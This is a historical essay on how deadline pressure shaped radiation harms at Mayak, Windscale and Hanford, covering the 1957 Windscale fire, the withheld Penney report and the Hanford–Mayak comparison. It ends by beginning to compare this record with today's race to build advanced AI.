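Storing waste in tanks was still far better than dumping it in a river. Most of the waste stayed in the tanks, and the leaks went into dry soil on a closed site, above groundwater that nobody nearby was drinking. Hanford's operators poured enormous volumes of weaker waste directly into the ground, but they kept most of the worst material where a later generation could deal with it, and this cost the wartime program relatively little. Mayak gave up that option for the waste it put into the Techa.

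### Whether there was still a deadline in 1957

The Kyshtym explosion of September 1957 is hard to blame on a deadline. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb eight years earlier, Stalin and Beria were dead, and nobody needed the plutonium from any particular month. Most of the discharges into the Techa are also hard to blame on a deadline, because the heaviest ones began in December 1949, more than three months after that test.

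Plutonium production nevertheless kept growing until at least 1955. Once the Soviet Union had its first bomb, it raced to build more, so the plant was still under pressure in the early 1950s even though it no longer had a fixed deadline. That made it harder to return to postponed work, because managers can catch up after a deadline passes, but when the target rises every year, there is always a reason to postpone the work again.

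The rush also affected the equipment. The plant started up without enough storage, and its managers needed tanks quickly once the survey had shown what was in the river. The tanks they got had instruments that nobody could reach. There is no direct evidence that the designers knew of this weakness and accepted it to save time, and they may have failed to foresee it. But a program with more time could have tested the design before filling the tanks with waste.

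Haste is a much weaker explanation for what happened after 1953. The managers had up to four years to find a way to replace the instruments or to expand the plant that treated the cooling water. When treatment capacity ran short, they could also have made less plutonium and so sent less waste to the tanks, but they cut the cooling instead. That protected output but did not bring any bomb test forward.

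The American tanks raise the same problem. A single steel liner was a defensible choice in 1943, when the builders had little stainless steel and the war was expected to end within a few years. It was much less defensible in 1964, when the government was still building single-shell tanks after several older ones had leaked.

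## The Windscale fire and the British deadline

Mayak no longer had a fixed deadline in 1957, but Britain did. Its government wanted to explode a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban, and had no time to build a new reactor to make the bomb materials. Engineers at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, therefore made them in a reactor designed to produce plutonium. On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the tank exploded at Mayak, the crew found the reactor on fire.

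### The race against a test ban

In July 1954 the Cabinet decided that Britain needed hydrogen bombs to remain a great power, according to Wikipedia's *Operation Grapple* (2024). Two years later Prime Minister Anthony Eden announced that Britain would test megaton-range weapons. RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* points out that this set a public standard for success. The Suez crisis that autumn hurt British prestige and made the government even more eager for hydrogen bombs. In April 1957 it adopted a defense policy that relied more on nuclear weapons and less on conventional forces, partly to save money.

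By then the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a nuclear test ban that might take effect in 1958. The British took this seriously, and all three countries did suspend testing in November 1958. Britain's first attempts, in May and June 1957, had not produced a successful hydrogen bomb, so its scientists were preparing to try again when the reactor caught fire.

The weapon designers wanted tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Windscale made it by putting cartridges of lithium and magnesium into Pile No. 1, one of its two reactors, where some lithium nuclei captured neutrons and split into helium and tritium. The reactor also irradiated bismuth to make polonium-210, which bomb designers used to help start the chain reaction.

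### A reactor cooled by air

The Windscale reactors were large blocks of graphite with horizontal channels for the fuel. Each fuel cartridge was a uranium rod about 30 centimeters long in a finned aluminum can, and each reactor held about 70,000 cartridges. Blowers forced air through the channels and up a chimney about 120 meters high. Workers pushed new cartridges in at the front, and the old ones fell out at the back into a channel of water.

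Hanford had cooled its reactors with water. For postwar Britain, the quickest way to get plutonium was to build air-cooled reactors with natural uranium fuel and a graphite moderator, according to *Windscale*, a short online history of the accident. A water-cooled reactor needed a remote site with plenty of very pure water, and using the one British site that seemed suitable might have delayed the project by two years.

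Air cooling also had a safety advantage. Because water absorbs neutrons, a reactor like Hanford's could run out of control within seconds if it suddenly lost its cooling water. An air-cooled reactor can't fail that way, but if its fuel catches fire, the cooling air feeds the flames and carries the smoke up the chimney.

The builders were already short of time before the first reactor started in October 1950. Lowry (2017) quotes the historian Lorna Arnold's account that they trimmed the fuel cartridges' cooling fins on site because the timetable did not allow them to send the cartridges back. The fins were made of aluminum, which absorbs some neutrons, so trimming them left more neutrons for the uranium.

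### Heat stored in the graphite

Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy, much as a bent spring does. The physicist Eugene Wigner, working in the United States, had predicted this effect. If the graphite warms enough, the atoms slip back and release the energy as heat. A gram of graphite that has stored 500 joules, and needs about 1.3 joules to warm by one degree, would heat up by nearly 400 °C if it released the energy all at once.

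Sources disagree about whether the British knew of the effect when they built the reactors. Nuclear Engineering International says it was not yet known, while other accounts say the Americans had warned them that it could start a fire. A 1946 American law had ended most exchange of nuclear information, so the designers had little data even if they received a warning. They encountered the problem when the second reactor grew unexpectedly hot soon after it started.

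The operators deliberately released the energy stored in the graphite, in a procedure called a Wigner release. They turned off the blowers and ran the reactor at low power until some of the graphite passed about 250 °C. The heat it gave off then warmed the graphite around it, so the release spread through the core on its own. Afterward, the operators cooled the core down. But over the years it became harder to get all the energy out.

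Managers also lengthened the interval between these heatings from 30,000 to 40,000 megawatt-days of operation. Popular accounts often give the second figure in megawatt-hours, but a reactor of 100 to 180 megawatts, the range in published descriptions, would reach 40,000 megawatt-hours in less than three weeks. At 180 megawatts, the interval grew from about 170 to 220 days of running. Production was interrupted less often, but more energy built up in the graphite before each heating.

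### New cartridges and too few thermometers

To get tritium faster, the engineers changed the cartridges again, making the fins smaller and putting more material inside each one. Windscale's staff warned that the new contents could burn easily, but their superiors ignored them to meet the test date, which made this a safety shortcut in the strict sense. When the first production run went well, the managers assumed the extra heat was not a problem and started full production.

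That run was weak evidence, because the operators could not measure the temperature everywhere in the core. Engineers had placed the thermocouples, which are electrical thermometers, where the original design would be hottest. The new cartridges moved the hottest places, and the pattern of heat changed again during a Wigner release, when the blowers were off. Adding thermocouples would have delayed production somewhat while engineers worked out where to put them, but that loss would have been very small compared with the value of the reactor.

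### The second heating

The operators began a Wigner release on 7 October. Temperatures in most of the core soon began to fall, although fuel channel 20/53 was still getting hotter, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025). The operators concluded that most of the graphite had not released its stored energy, so they heated the core again on the morning of 8 October. This time the release seemed to work.

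On 10 October the core should have been cooling, but one thermocouple reading rose to about 400 °C. The operators increased the airflow to bring the temperature down. When instruments in the chimney then detected radioactivity, the operators thought a cartridge had burst, as others had before, but fuel was burning and the added air was feeding the fire.

The remote scanner for checking the core had jammed, so Tom Hughes, the reactor manager's deputy, went to the front of the reactor with a colleague, removed an inspection plug and saw red-hot fuel. The fire had probably been burning for almost two days. That evening, observers looking through a hole in the top of the reactor saw a glow at 6:46 p.m., yellow flames at 8:00 and blue flames at 8:30.

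### Putting the fire out

Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, was at home looking after his family, who had influenza, when his boss called him in. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he took off his radiation badge so nobody could send him home for exceeding the dose limit. Some Mayak scientists had done much the same. Tuohy judged that about 120 channels were on fire.

Workers pushed undamaged cartridges out of the channels around the fire to stop it spreading. They tried to force out the burning ones with scaffolding poles, but the cartridges had swollen and stuck, and one pole came back dripping molten metal. Then they tried carbon dioxide from a 25-tonne delivery to the new reactors next door. It had no effect, which is not surprising, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide.

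The remaining option was water, which could react with the hot metal to produce hydrogen and cause an explosion. Replacing the air with water might also restart the chain reaction. But the managers had learned that if the graphite got much hotter than 1,200 °C, it might release more stored energy and set the whole reactor on fire. On the morning of 11 October, firefighters fed hoses into channels above the flames. At first nothing happened. Then Tuohy shut off the blowers, which had kept the building bearable for the firefighters, and the fire died down. The sequence suggests that cutting off the air mattered most, although the crew kept water flowing for at least another day to cool the core.

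### Cockcroft's filters

The smoke had to pass through filters that the reactor's designers had not wanted. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, began calculating what would happen if fuel caught fire and the cooling air carried it up the chimney. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him that nobody could filter two tons of air a second, and the minutes of one meeting did not record Price's concern.

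Price took the problem to a senior colleague, who took it to Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft. Cockcroft returned from a trip to the United States convinced that the chimneys needed filters. By then the chimneys were too far along for builders to fit filters at the bottom, so they assembled the filters on the ground and winched them to the top. The office of Sir Christopher Hinton, who was in charge of building the plant, called them "Cockcroft's follies". Many people thought they were a waste of money and time.

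By one common estimate, the filters caught about 95 percent of the radioactive dust during the fire. They were much less effective against gases, including iodine vapor, so iodine became the main danger outside the plant.

Price had also worried that a cartridge might miss the water channel at the back of the reactor and break open. Cartridges often missed it, and workers routinely went in with shovels to scoop them into the water. The scientist Frank Leslie later found radioactivity around the site and in the nearby village, but the authorities kept his findings secret, even from the plant's staff.

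Cockcroft's filters probably survived the pressure to save money and time because he could order them himself. The scientists who wanted washrooms at Mayak could only recommend them. Cockcroft also acted before the chimneys were finished. The engineers who objected to the tritium cartridges in 1957 had no such authority, and the reactor was already running.

### Iodine in the milk

The wind first carried the radioactive smoke northeast, then turned and took most of it southeast over England and on to the rest of Europe. The early estimate was that the fire released 20,000 curies of iodine-131. The reactor's own instruments had recorded little useful data, so Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, reanalyzed the weather and contamination measurements. They estimated the iodine-131 release at about 49,000 curies and raised the estimate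 for polonium-210 from about 240 curies to about 1,100.

Even the higher estimate of the iodine released in the Windscale fire, Britain's worst nuclear accident, is only about a fifteenth of what Hanford released in the course of running the plant, through production and experiments. The difference in exposure for people nearby was even greater, because British officials stopped people near Windscale from drinking contaminated milk.

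Officials did not evacuate anyone, but they banned milk that contained more than 0.1 microcurie of iodine per liter, a limit meant to keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 20 rads. The ban first covered a small number of farms, then about 500 square kilometers. It lasted around six weeks in the worst-affected area, and farmers poured away some three million liters of milk. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, paid them £60,000.

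The milk ban roughly halved the total thyroid dose to people in Cumbria, the county around the plant, but it did not reach everyone in time. Doctors measured iodine in 125 people downwind, including 29 children, and the highest dose in a child was 16 rads. Some children who were not measured may have received 36 rads, well above the level the ban was meant to prevent.

### Estimating the cancers

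In 1983, official scientists included polonium in their calculations for the first time and estimated that the fire would cause 33 cancer deaths. By 1988 the estimate was about 100 deaths and 90 other cancers. Garland and Wakeford's work raised the estimated total from about 200 cases to about 240, according to Gazette Nucléaire. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) also reports several dozen more cases. The estimated number of cancers rose by much less than the estimated amount of radioactive material released, probably because earlier dose estimates relied partly on measurements in milk, air and people.

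These numbers are calculated from doses, and no study has found the additional cancers. A 2024 study, reviewed by Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, examined thyroid cancer among people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958. Five of the roughly 4,700 people born in the more contaminated areas developed the disease between 1981 and 2020, compared with about seven expected from the rate in the rest of the county. None of the 643 people born in the most contaminated area developed it.

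The researchers concluded that the fire had not greatly increased the risk of thyroid cancer. However, scientists had predicted only about eight extra cases among everyone in the affected parts of Cumbria. The study's range of uncertainty allows for about four extra cases among the people it followed, so the study can't distinguish the predicted effect from no effect.

The plant's workers fared better than might be expected. Of the 96 whose thyroids were checked, one had a dose of 95 rads, but the next highest dose was 21 rads and the average was 0.4. *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers* (2010) followed those involved in the fire for fifty years and found no measurable effect on their health, although the group was too small to detect any slight increase in risk.

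### The Penney inquiry

The Authority needed an explanation quickly, and the government chose Sir William Penney, the head of British atomic weapons research, to lead the inquiry. He knew the subject, but his own program used Windscale's plutonium, so he was hardly independent. His team interviewed 37 people, some of them exhausted from fighting the fire, and examined 73 technical exhibits. He submitted his report on 26 October, about two weeks after the fire.

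Penney concluded that the main cause was the second heating, which the operators had applied "too soon and too rapidly" while parts of the core were still warming. He thought this heating had most likely burst one or more uranium cartridges, exposing uranium that then burned, but he could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had failed first. He praised how the staff handled the fire but strongly criticized the organization and the equipment.

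Arnold, the Authority's official historian, studied the government papers three decades later for *Windscale, 1957: Anatomy of a Nuclear Accident* and thought the exact cause was still unclear. If a lithium-magnesium cartridge started the fire, the material that burned first was in the reactor because of the rush to make tritium. If a uranium cartridge started it, the link to the deadline is less direct, since the reactor would have stored Wigner energy even if it had made only plutonium. In either case, the tritium program had changed the temperatures in a core whose thermometers were badly placed, which made a mistake during the heating more likely.

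Arnold considered the accident inevitable by then and thought the government had blamed the operators unfairly. There is good evidence that the blame was unfair. David Mosey, who worked in nuclear safety in Canada, found that the operators' only formal written guidance for a difficult procedure was a memo of fewer than a hundred words. They also had no thermometer where it mattered. Reheating the core was a mistake, but their managers had given them little chance to avoid it. It is harder to accept that the fire was inevitable, because a slower or later second heating might have prevented it that October.

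### Withholding the report

The Authority wanted to publish Penney's report in full, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused. Although he admired its honesty, he feared that its criticism might destroy public confidence in the nuclear program and threaten a new nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Even Hinton, who by then ran the electricity industry, did not receive a copy.

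In November the government published a shorter paper for the public. In its introduction, Macmillan blamed the accident partly on inadequate instruments and partly on errors of judgment by unnamed staff. Journalists tried to identify the staff, and at least one named a man who had been away throughout the fire. Macmillan's charge had some basis, because Penney had criticized the second heating. But readers could not see the rest of Penney's criticism, so they could not judge how much of the blame belonged to the operators' superiors.

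Macmillan spoke about the accident in the House of Commons on 8 November, according to the BBC. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* records that Britain exploded its first successful hydrogen bomb over the Pacific the same day, with a yield of 1.8 megatons. Tritium still in the reactor when the heating began a month earlier is very unlikely to have reached that bomb, but it might have gone into Britain's 1958 tests.

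On 8 May 1986, twelve days after the Chernobyl accident, a member of Parliament asked when the government had published the full report on Windscale, and a minister replied by listing the shorter paper of 1957 and a technical report of 1958 (Hansard, 1986). The government released Penney's report in January 1988, after the usual thirty years. Arnold had persuaded officials to release all the papers on the accident together, so that people could read the report alongside the evidence.

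### The reforms

Macmillan set up three committees to study the lessons of the fire. One examined the reactors' design and the release of Wigner energy. Penney had called for clearer responsibility for health and safety and better limits on radiation doses, and the Authority reorganized its safety work. It never restarted the damaged reactor and also closed the undamaged one. Pile No. 1 still contains about 15 tonnes of uranium fuel.

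The most lasting reform was the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which began work around 1960 and could refuse a license to an unsafe plant. Ronald Gausden, who was in charge of the Windscale reactors when the fire broke out, joined it that year and became chief inspector in 1976. Inspectors with that power could have insisted on better instruments before approving the tritium program, but the licensing law at first exempted the Authority's own sites, including Windscale.

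## How much of the harm was due to urgency

At Windscale, the deadline explains the new cartridges but not why the government kept Penney's report secret for thirty years. In most of the other cases, too, urgency explains some decisions but not others. Haste caused a harm only if people knew of the hazard, had a safer course, and rejected it because it would have taken longer. If the safer course would have taken no extra time, a deadline is a poor explanation for not choosing it, although people in a hurry may have given it little thought.

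| Decision | Hazard known? | Safer course | Delay | Was time the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing Trinity without an outside check of the ignition argument | As a possibility | Give the written argument to new reviewers | Days or weeks | No record of it |
| Plutonium work at Los Alamos before there was a urine test | Yes | Wait for the test | About a year | Yes |
| Injecting patients without their consent | Yes | Ask them | None | No |
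| Assembling bomb cores by hand | Yes | Build remote apparatus | Probably months | Yes, until August 1945 |
| Short cooling of Hanford's fuel | Disputed | Wait 60 days longer | Two months, once | Yes, until August 1945 |
| Firing Trinity on 16 July | Yes | Wait for better weather | Two days or more | Yes |
| Not warning people near Trinity | Yes | Warn them | None | No, secrecy and fear of lawsuits |
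| Emptying Mayak's reactor by hand | Yes | Let the fuel decay first | Three months | Yes |
| Leaving washrooms out at Mayak | Yes | Build them | Probably weeks | Yes |
| Pouring waste into the Techa | Yes | Build tanks | Disputed | Disputed |
| Neglecting the tank that exploded at Mayak | Disputed | Replace the instruments and add water | None to any bomb test | No |
| New cartridges at Windscale | Yes | Add thermometers first | Probably weeks | Yes |
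| Leaving islanders downwind of the Bravo test | Disputed | Move them first | Probably days | No record of it |

Seven of the thirteen decisions were made to save time, though for two of them that was the reason only until Japan surrendered. This count doesn't measure harm, because some decisions affected far more people than others.

### The disputed entries

The dispute over Hanford's iodine releases is about how much the plant's managers knew. They understood radioactive decay, but they may not have realized how radioactive material would reach people through food. *Plutonium's Fatal Attraction* (Brown 2022) describes studies that DuPont, the chemical company that built and first ran Hanford, set up there in the 1940s before leaving in 1946. Researchers found that radioactive gases could hover over the area for long periods, that plants readily took up radioactive material from the soil,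 and that fish concentrated it to at least sixty times the level in the water. These findings don't prove that anyone had considered whether iodine could reach people through milk, but they make ignorance a weaker excuse for the releases that continued into 1947.

The dispute over the Techa is about how much production Mayak would have lost by not dumping waste in the river. Brown writes that the plant's underground containers for high-level waste were overflowing by 1949, and that the directors chose the river over stopping production while builders made more. *Plutopia forever*, the historian Alexei Kojevnikov's 2014 review of her book, likewise says that the managers did not dare interrupt production. Other accounts say that proper tanks weren't ready until 1953. If so, halting the plant in December 1949 until it had tanks could have meant a gap of more than three years. Building tanks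 in 1946 would have been far less disruptive, and would have spared the managers the choice between polluting the river and delaying the bombs.

It is uncertain whether anyone at Mayak knew that a dry tank of waste could explode. But the operators knew that the waste needed cooling, which was reason enough to replace the broken instruments. Replacing them would not have delayed any bomb.

The Bravo test of 1 March 1954 was the largest American nuclear explosion. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) calls it the only American test that caused prompt harm to civilians. Fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands within hours, and about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation before or during the emergency evacuations. Los Alamos had badly underestimated the yield, so part of the hazard was unknown. But officials had known about fallout since Trinity, and the Navy had evacuated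 Rongelap, one of these atolls, before its 1946 tests. Moving the people of Rongelap again before Bravo would have protected them even if nobody foresaw the error in the yield.

### Hanford and Mayak

Comparing the plutonium plants at Hanford and Mayak gives the strongest evidence that haste was not the only cause of harm. Both used graphite reactors with uranium slugs in water-cooled aluminum tubes, and both separated the plutonium by precipitating it from solution. Hanford's first reactor started less than two years after the first chain reaction in December 1942, and Mayak's started about eighteen months after the small experimental reactor in Moscow. The official daily radiation limit for workers was the same at both plants, about a tenth of a rem.

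Workers' actual doses were very different. Azizova and colleagues give an average total gamma dose to the liver of 0.43 gray for the 22,377 Mayak workers hired up to 1982. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* uses the dose at the worker's badge and gives an average of 0.54 sievert for men. It reports that 17 percent of workers received more than 1 sievert and that the highest total was 8.43 sievert. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* calls Mayak's external doses "substantially larger" than Hanford's but gives no figure for Hanford.

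Studies of Hanford workers have generally found average career doses of a few hundredths of a sievert, and the Los Alamos average was similar. The average Mayak worker received more than ten times the average Hanford worker's dose. In 1951 alone, the Mayak average was 0.3 sievert, several times a typical Hanford worker's career total.

Both plants were rushed, so haste alone can't explain this gap. Haste may still have caused much of the harm at Mayak in combination with something that Hanford didn't have, and there are several possibilities.

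One alternative explanation is lack of knowledge. *Correction of confidence intervals* attributes the exposures at Mayak to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. The Americans had certainly had more practice. A pilot reactor in Tennessee had been making plutonium since November 1943, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *B Reactor*, and Hanford had its own test reactor and a small trial separation plant. Soviet spies were little help, because Hanford, unlike Los Alamos, is not known to have leaked secrets, as Kojevnikov points out. But if ignorance were the main cause, doses should have fallen as people learned, and they were still very high in 1951, after the radiochemical plant had been running for more than two years.

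Hanford's design better explains its low doses. The Army's official history, by the Manhattan District (1946), lists the problems the designers had to solve, including protecting health and producing bombs in time to matter in the war. The designers put the reactors and the separation plants in widely separated areas so that an accident in one would not stop the others. Each reactor had an iron shield, an outer shield and thick concrete walls. Operators could stop the chain reaction with control rods, with separate safety rods or, if the rods failed, with a borax solution. Electric pumps supplied the cooling water, with steam pumps as backup if the power failed. The designers also provided storage for the separation waste because it was too radioactive to put in the river.

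An official history can be expected to favor its own side, but this one also describes waste. Hanford's builders installed equipment to remove gases from the cooling water at every reactor, and a plant to remove minerals at one of them, and neither turned out to be necessary. The project had the resources to take precautions it might not need.

DuPont's experience is hard to separate from the money and industry behind it. The aluminum tubes are a good example, because corroded tubes forced Mayak to empty its reactor in 1949. George Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalls that Hanford's tubes needed ribs of a special alloy, since slugs would have stuck to ribs of pure aluminum. Only one machine in the world could make tubes 50 feet long, and it was making wing parts for bombers. The government ordered the manufacturer to stop and make about 2,000 tubes instead. Mayak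 also had very high priority, but the Soviet Union was recovering from invasion and had few such factories to commandeer.

Coerced labor does not directly account for Mayak's high average exposures, because the register behind those averages leaves out prisoners and soldiers. The averages cover permanent staff, many of them trained engineers and chemists. Kojevnikov says that a sense of duty carried over from the war motivated the staff, and that leading scientists and generals exposed themselves too. Vladimir Chervinsky, a construction worker whose letter Kosenko quotes, wrote that he and others like him might spend an hour or more where a plant operator stayed only a minute. The true gap between Mayak and Hanford is therefore wider than the recorded one. Coerced labor also removed a pressure that Hanford's managers faced, because their workers could quit, and early in the project about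 a tenth of them did so every month.

Health staff had more influence in the United States, but it was limited. In 1943 a DuPont executive warned the Army that five micrograms of plutonium entering the body would be lethal, and a project medical officer wrote "Wrong!" in the margin. The officer was probably right, since doctors later injected several patients with about that much and none is known to have died from it. But the exchange shows that the company could be more cautious than the doctors. A more important difference was that American health staff could see the dose readings, while Mayak's doctors could not until about 1954. Doses at Mayak fell by more than half in 1953 and 1954, as the doctors gained access to workplaces and records. Officials also halved the dose limit in 1953, and the equipment was improving, so the doctors' access does not explain the whole drop.

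Hanford's better equipment probably explains most of the gap between Hanford and Mayak in the first year or two. After that, Mayak's managers kept exceeding a limit they knew about, and the lack of anyone able to stop them explains this more convincingly than a lack of knowledge does.

### Brown's case that the plants were alike

In *Plutopia* (2013), Kate Brown argues that the two plants had much more in common than the Cold War rivals liked to admit. Both governments built comfortable towns for their permanent workers, who accepted secrecy and surveillance in return. In the Carnegie Council interview *Plutopia* (2017), Brown says that residents "gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights". According to the Wilson Center, people in Mayak's city voted to keep their fences and guards after the Soviet Union collapsed.

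Brown also finds similar habits in waste handling. Hanford's engineers pumped liquid waste into wells and trenches, relied on distance to dilute it, and put the worst of it in tanks meant to last ten years. She argues that Soviet leaders followed this example. Both plants gave much of the dirty work to temporary workers, often from ethnic minorities. Kojevnikov adds that neither plant tracked these workers' health after they left.

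This is a serious objection to any comparison based on the health of permanent staff. If Hanford's records omit its most exposed workers, its average is too low. But there is no sign of exposures at Hanford comparable to those of the soldiers at Mayak who each received 45 roentgens in three months, and it would take a great many such cases to close a tenfold gap.

The Carnegie Council also says that over several decades each plant released almost four times as much radiation as Chernobyl. Even if that is correct, a total in curies combines materials that behave very differently, and it is a poor guide to doses. Radioactive material in the huge, fast-flowing Columbia did not reach people in the same way as material in a small river that villagers drank from.

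Kojevnikov finds Brown careful about unreliable witnesses. He also notes that she could not enter Mayak's closed city and that she relied for parts of its early history on books about atomic spies, which he considers a poor source. Her evidence is therefore weakest for the years when worker doses were highest. It is much stronger, and she is largely right, on how the Soviet and American governments handled waste, secrecy and the people living near the plants. The similarities between the two governments make it harder to blame the harm on the Soviet system alone.

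### Spare tubes and a remote site

Haste and safety did not always conflict at Hanford. The physicist Eugene Wigner designed the reactor with 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont built it with 2,004. Some scientists complained that the company was too cautious, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Alvin Weinberg (2004), who had worked with Wigner, recalled that Wigner wanted a quick and dirty way to make plutonium and thought DuPont was needlessly slow.

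In September 1944 the operators started the reactor with somewhat more than 1,500 tubes loaded. Within hours it began to shut itself down. The cause was xenon-135, an extremely strong neutron absorber that forms as fission products decay. It builds up as the reactor runs, until too few neutrons are left to sustain the chain reaction. After the reactor stops, the xenon decays and the reactor can start again, but then the xenon builds up and stops it again. Nobody had seen this before because earlier reactors ran at much lower power.

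Adding fuel provided more neutrons, and by Bankoff's account the reactor settled at steady power with about 1,950 tubes loaded. DuPont had added a margin of one third to the number of tubes. A margin of one quarter would have given 1,875, which would not have been enough.

Participants disagree about who deserves the credit. Bankoff names Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work and was following normal practice in chemical engineering. Weinberg had heard that Enrico Fermi suggested the larger number and that George Graves, another DuPont engineer, made the decision. He also explains that the smaller design was due to a shortage of uranium, which had eased by the time DuPont took over. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* reproduces a poem in which Graves's colleagues teased him for insisting on spare capacity because "the longhairs may have missed".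 The engineers had left room for an error they couldn't identify in advance, but none of these accounts suggests that they had predicted xenon.

Without the spare tubes, the reactor could still have run at low power, where less xenon builds up, and the Hiroshima bomb contained no plutonium. Bankoff therefore goes too far in thinking that the reactor would have been useless and that the United States would probably have had to invade Japan. But Carr points out that enriched uranium was too scarce to make more bombs of the Hiroshima type quickly, so a failure at Hanford would have left the United States with very few weapons in 1945. Builders could not easily have added the tubes later because thick shielding surrounded the reactor.

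DuPont's extra reactor tubes at Hanford saved far more time than they took to add. Mayak had no spare uranium, so when its reactor tubes failed, its managers could not set the fuel aside and load more. However, DuPont's extra tubes protected production, which made them easier to justify than a precaution that protected only people living nearby. Hanford was soon processing fuel that had barely cooled.

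The choice of site did protect the public. According to the Department of Energy's *The Selection of Hanford, WA*, Arthur Compton first favored dunes on Lake Michigan, close to his Chicago laboratory, and then the project's site in Tennessee. But DuPont was very concerned about the hazards, and the Tennessee site was uncomfortably close to Knoxville in case of a catastrophe. In December 1942 the planners decided that each separation plant needed a four-mile safety zone and that the nearest town should be at least ten miles away. Officials met on 14 December, had a recommendation by the end of the month, and received final approval for Hanford on 9 February 1943.

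The search for a remote site took eight weeks, although moving workers and materials to an isolated desert took further effort. The planners chose the site partly for safety and partly because the plant needed a great deal of cold water and electric power. The government removed the people already living there, in several small towns and a settlement of the Wanapum, a Native American people. By contrast, *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* puts Mayak's own city only 5 to 10 kilometers from the plant, closer than the American planners would have allowed any town.

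### Other explanations for the harm

Much of the worst harm came after the first deadline had passed, including the heaviest discharges into the Techa, the highest average doses at Mayak and the tank explosion. Something other than that deadline has to explain this later harm.

Some of the harm came from ignorance, and more time would not have prevented it. Specialists set the prewar tolerance dose too high even though they were in no hurry, because the cancers it allowed took years to appear. But ignorance cannot explain decisions to exceed a limit or ignore a warning.

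Because of secrecy, people continued to be exposed when a warning would have protected them. The Ratliffs kept drinking from their cistern after the war, and villagers used the Techa River for years. Secrecy also kept experts from learning from one another's accidents. Both secrecy and haste came from the arms race, but secrecy lasted much longer, and it often protected officials from embarrassment or lawsuits.

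Cost explains some long postponements, such as the American decision to keep building cheap single-shell tanks until 1964. Brown considers cost important at Mayak too, though it explains the lack of waste tanks better than the lack of washrooms, and it can't explain why nobody told the villagers that the river was contaminated.

Disregard for certain people explains who was harmed. A deadline may require someone to enter a contaminated room, but it doesn't require that person to be a conscript who barely understands the language. Doctors injected patients without asking them, and officials moved some contaminated villages years after others. Carr writes, however, that Groves would not accept a site for the Trinity test that displaced Native Americans, supposedly because he wanted to avoid dealing with Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior. If so, the prospect of negotiating with an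 official outside the project protected people whom Groves might otherwise have ignored, though nobody did the same for the Wanapum at Hanford.

So many bad practices lasted because there was no outside oversight. Managers who met their targets had little reason to reconsider a shortcut, and nobody else had both the information and the power to make them do so. Oversight would have mattered most for harms that urgency explains poorly, such as those from four years of neglected instruments at Mayak. It would not have prevented every harm, since an inspector in 1944 would have shared the mistaken beliefs of the time about safe doses.

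Urgency therefore explains many of the first decisions well, but it does little to explain how long the harm went on. Its indirect influence was larger, because governments used the emergency to justify secrecy and remove outside checks, then kept the secrecy and left the checks out after the emergency ended.

### The argument that delay would also have cost lives

People in these programs had a serious defense of the risks they took. Some of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos believed that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Carr describes fighting in Burma, China, Borneo and the Philippines in the summer of 1945, and heavy bombing of Japanese cities. If the bomb could end the war, each day of delay would also mean more deaths.

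The argument can be put as a simple calculation:

lives lost by waiting = p × L × t

where p is the chance that the bomb ends the war, L is the number of people dying in the war each day, and t is the delay in days. Suppose that p is one half and L is 1,000, a deliberately low figure. Cooling Hanford's fuel for another 60 days would then have cost about 30,000 lives. No study suggests that the wartime iodine releases killed anything like that number. On these assumptions, the short cooling was justified until August 1945.

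The calculation depends heavily on p, and historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week. It also leaves out the people the bombs killed. Even if the argument is right, it applies only where a precaution would have delayed the bomb. Asking patients for consent or warning ranchers after the war would have caused no delay (t = 0), so skipping these steps saved no lives. The argument is also weak for the date of Trinity, because Groves chose that date for a conference, and testing the bomb two days later might not have delayed its use by two days.

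Another reply is that the people who bore the risk had no say in it. Defenders can answer that conscripted soldiers had no say either, and that a government at war has to put some people in danger to save others. That is a fair point about the first months of 1945. But unlike the ranchers and the hospital patients, soldiers knew they were in danger and could expect medical care and a pension if they were hurt.

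Soviet veterans made a similar case. According to Kosenko, patriotic memoirists argued that the country had to forge a shield after Hiroshima, while critical ones asked whether anyone had thought about the people. Soviet leaders had real grounds for fear, four years after a war that had killed more than 20 million of their citizens. But they were not fighting the United States, so an earlier bomb only might have saved lives, while the workers sorting fuel by hand were certain to be exposed to radiation. The defense is weakest for Britain, which already had atomic bombs and an American ally in 1957. Failing to test the new bomb before a test ban would have deprived the government of a weapon and some prestige, but Britain was not fighting a war that the bomb could end.

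## What the nuclear record says about a race to build AI

The argument that a delay would be worse than a shortcut has returned in the debate about artificial intelligence. Several American companies are competing to build AI that can do most intellectual work better than people, and many people in those companies and in government fear that China will do it first. Both those who want to speed up this work and those who want to slow it down cite the Manhattan Project.

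### Who draws the comparison

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also note that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research (statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Better AI could then build still better AI, a process known as an intelligence explosion.

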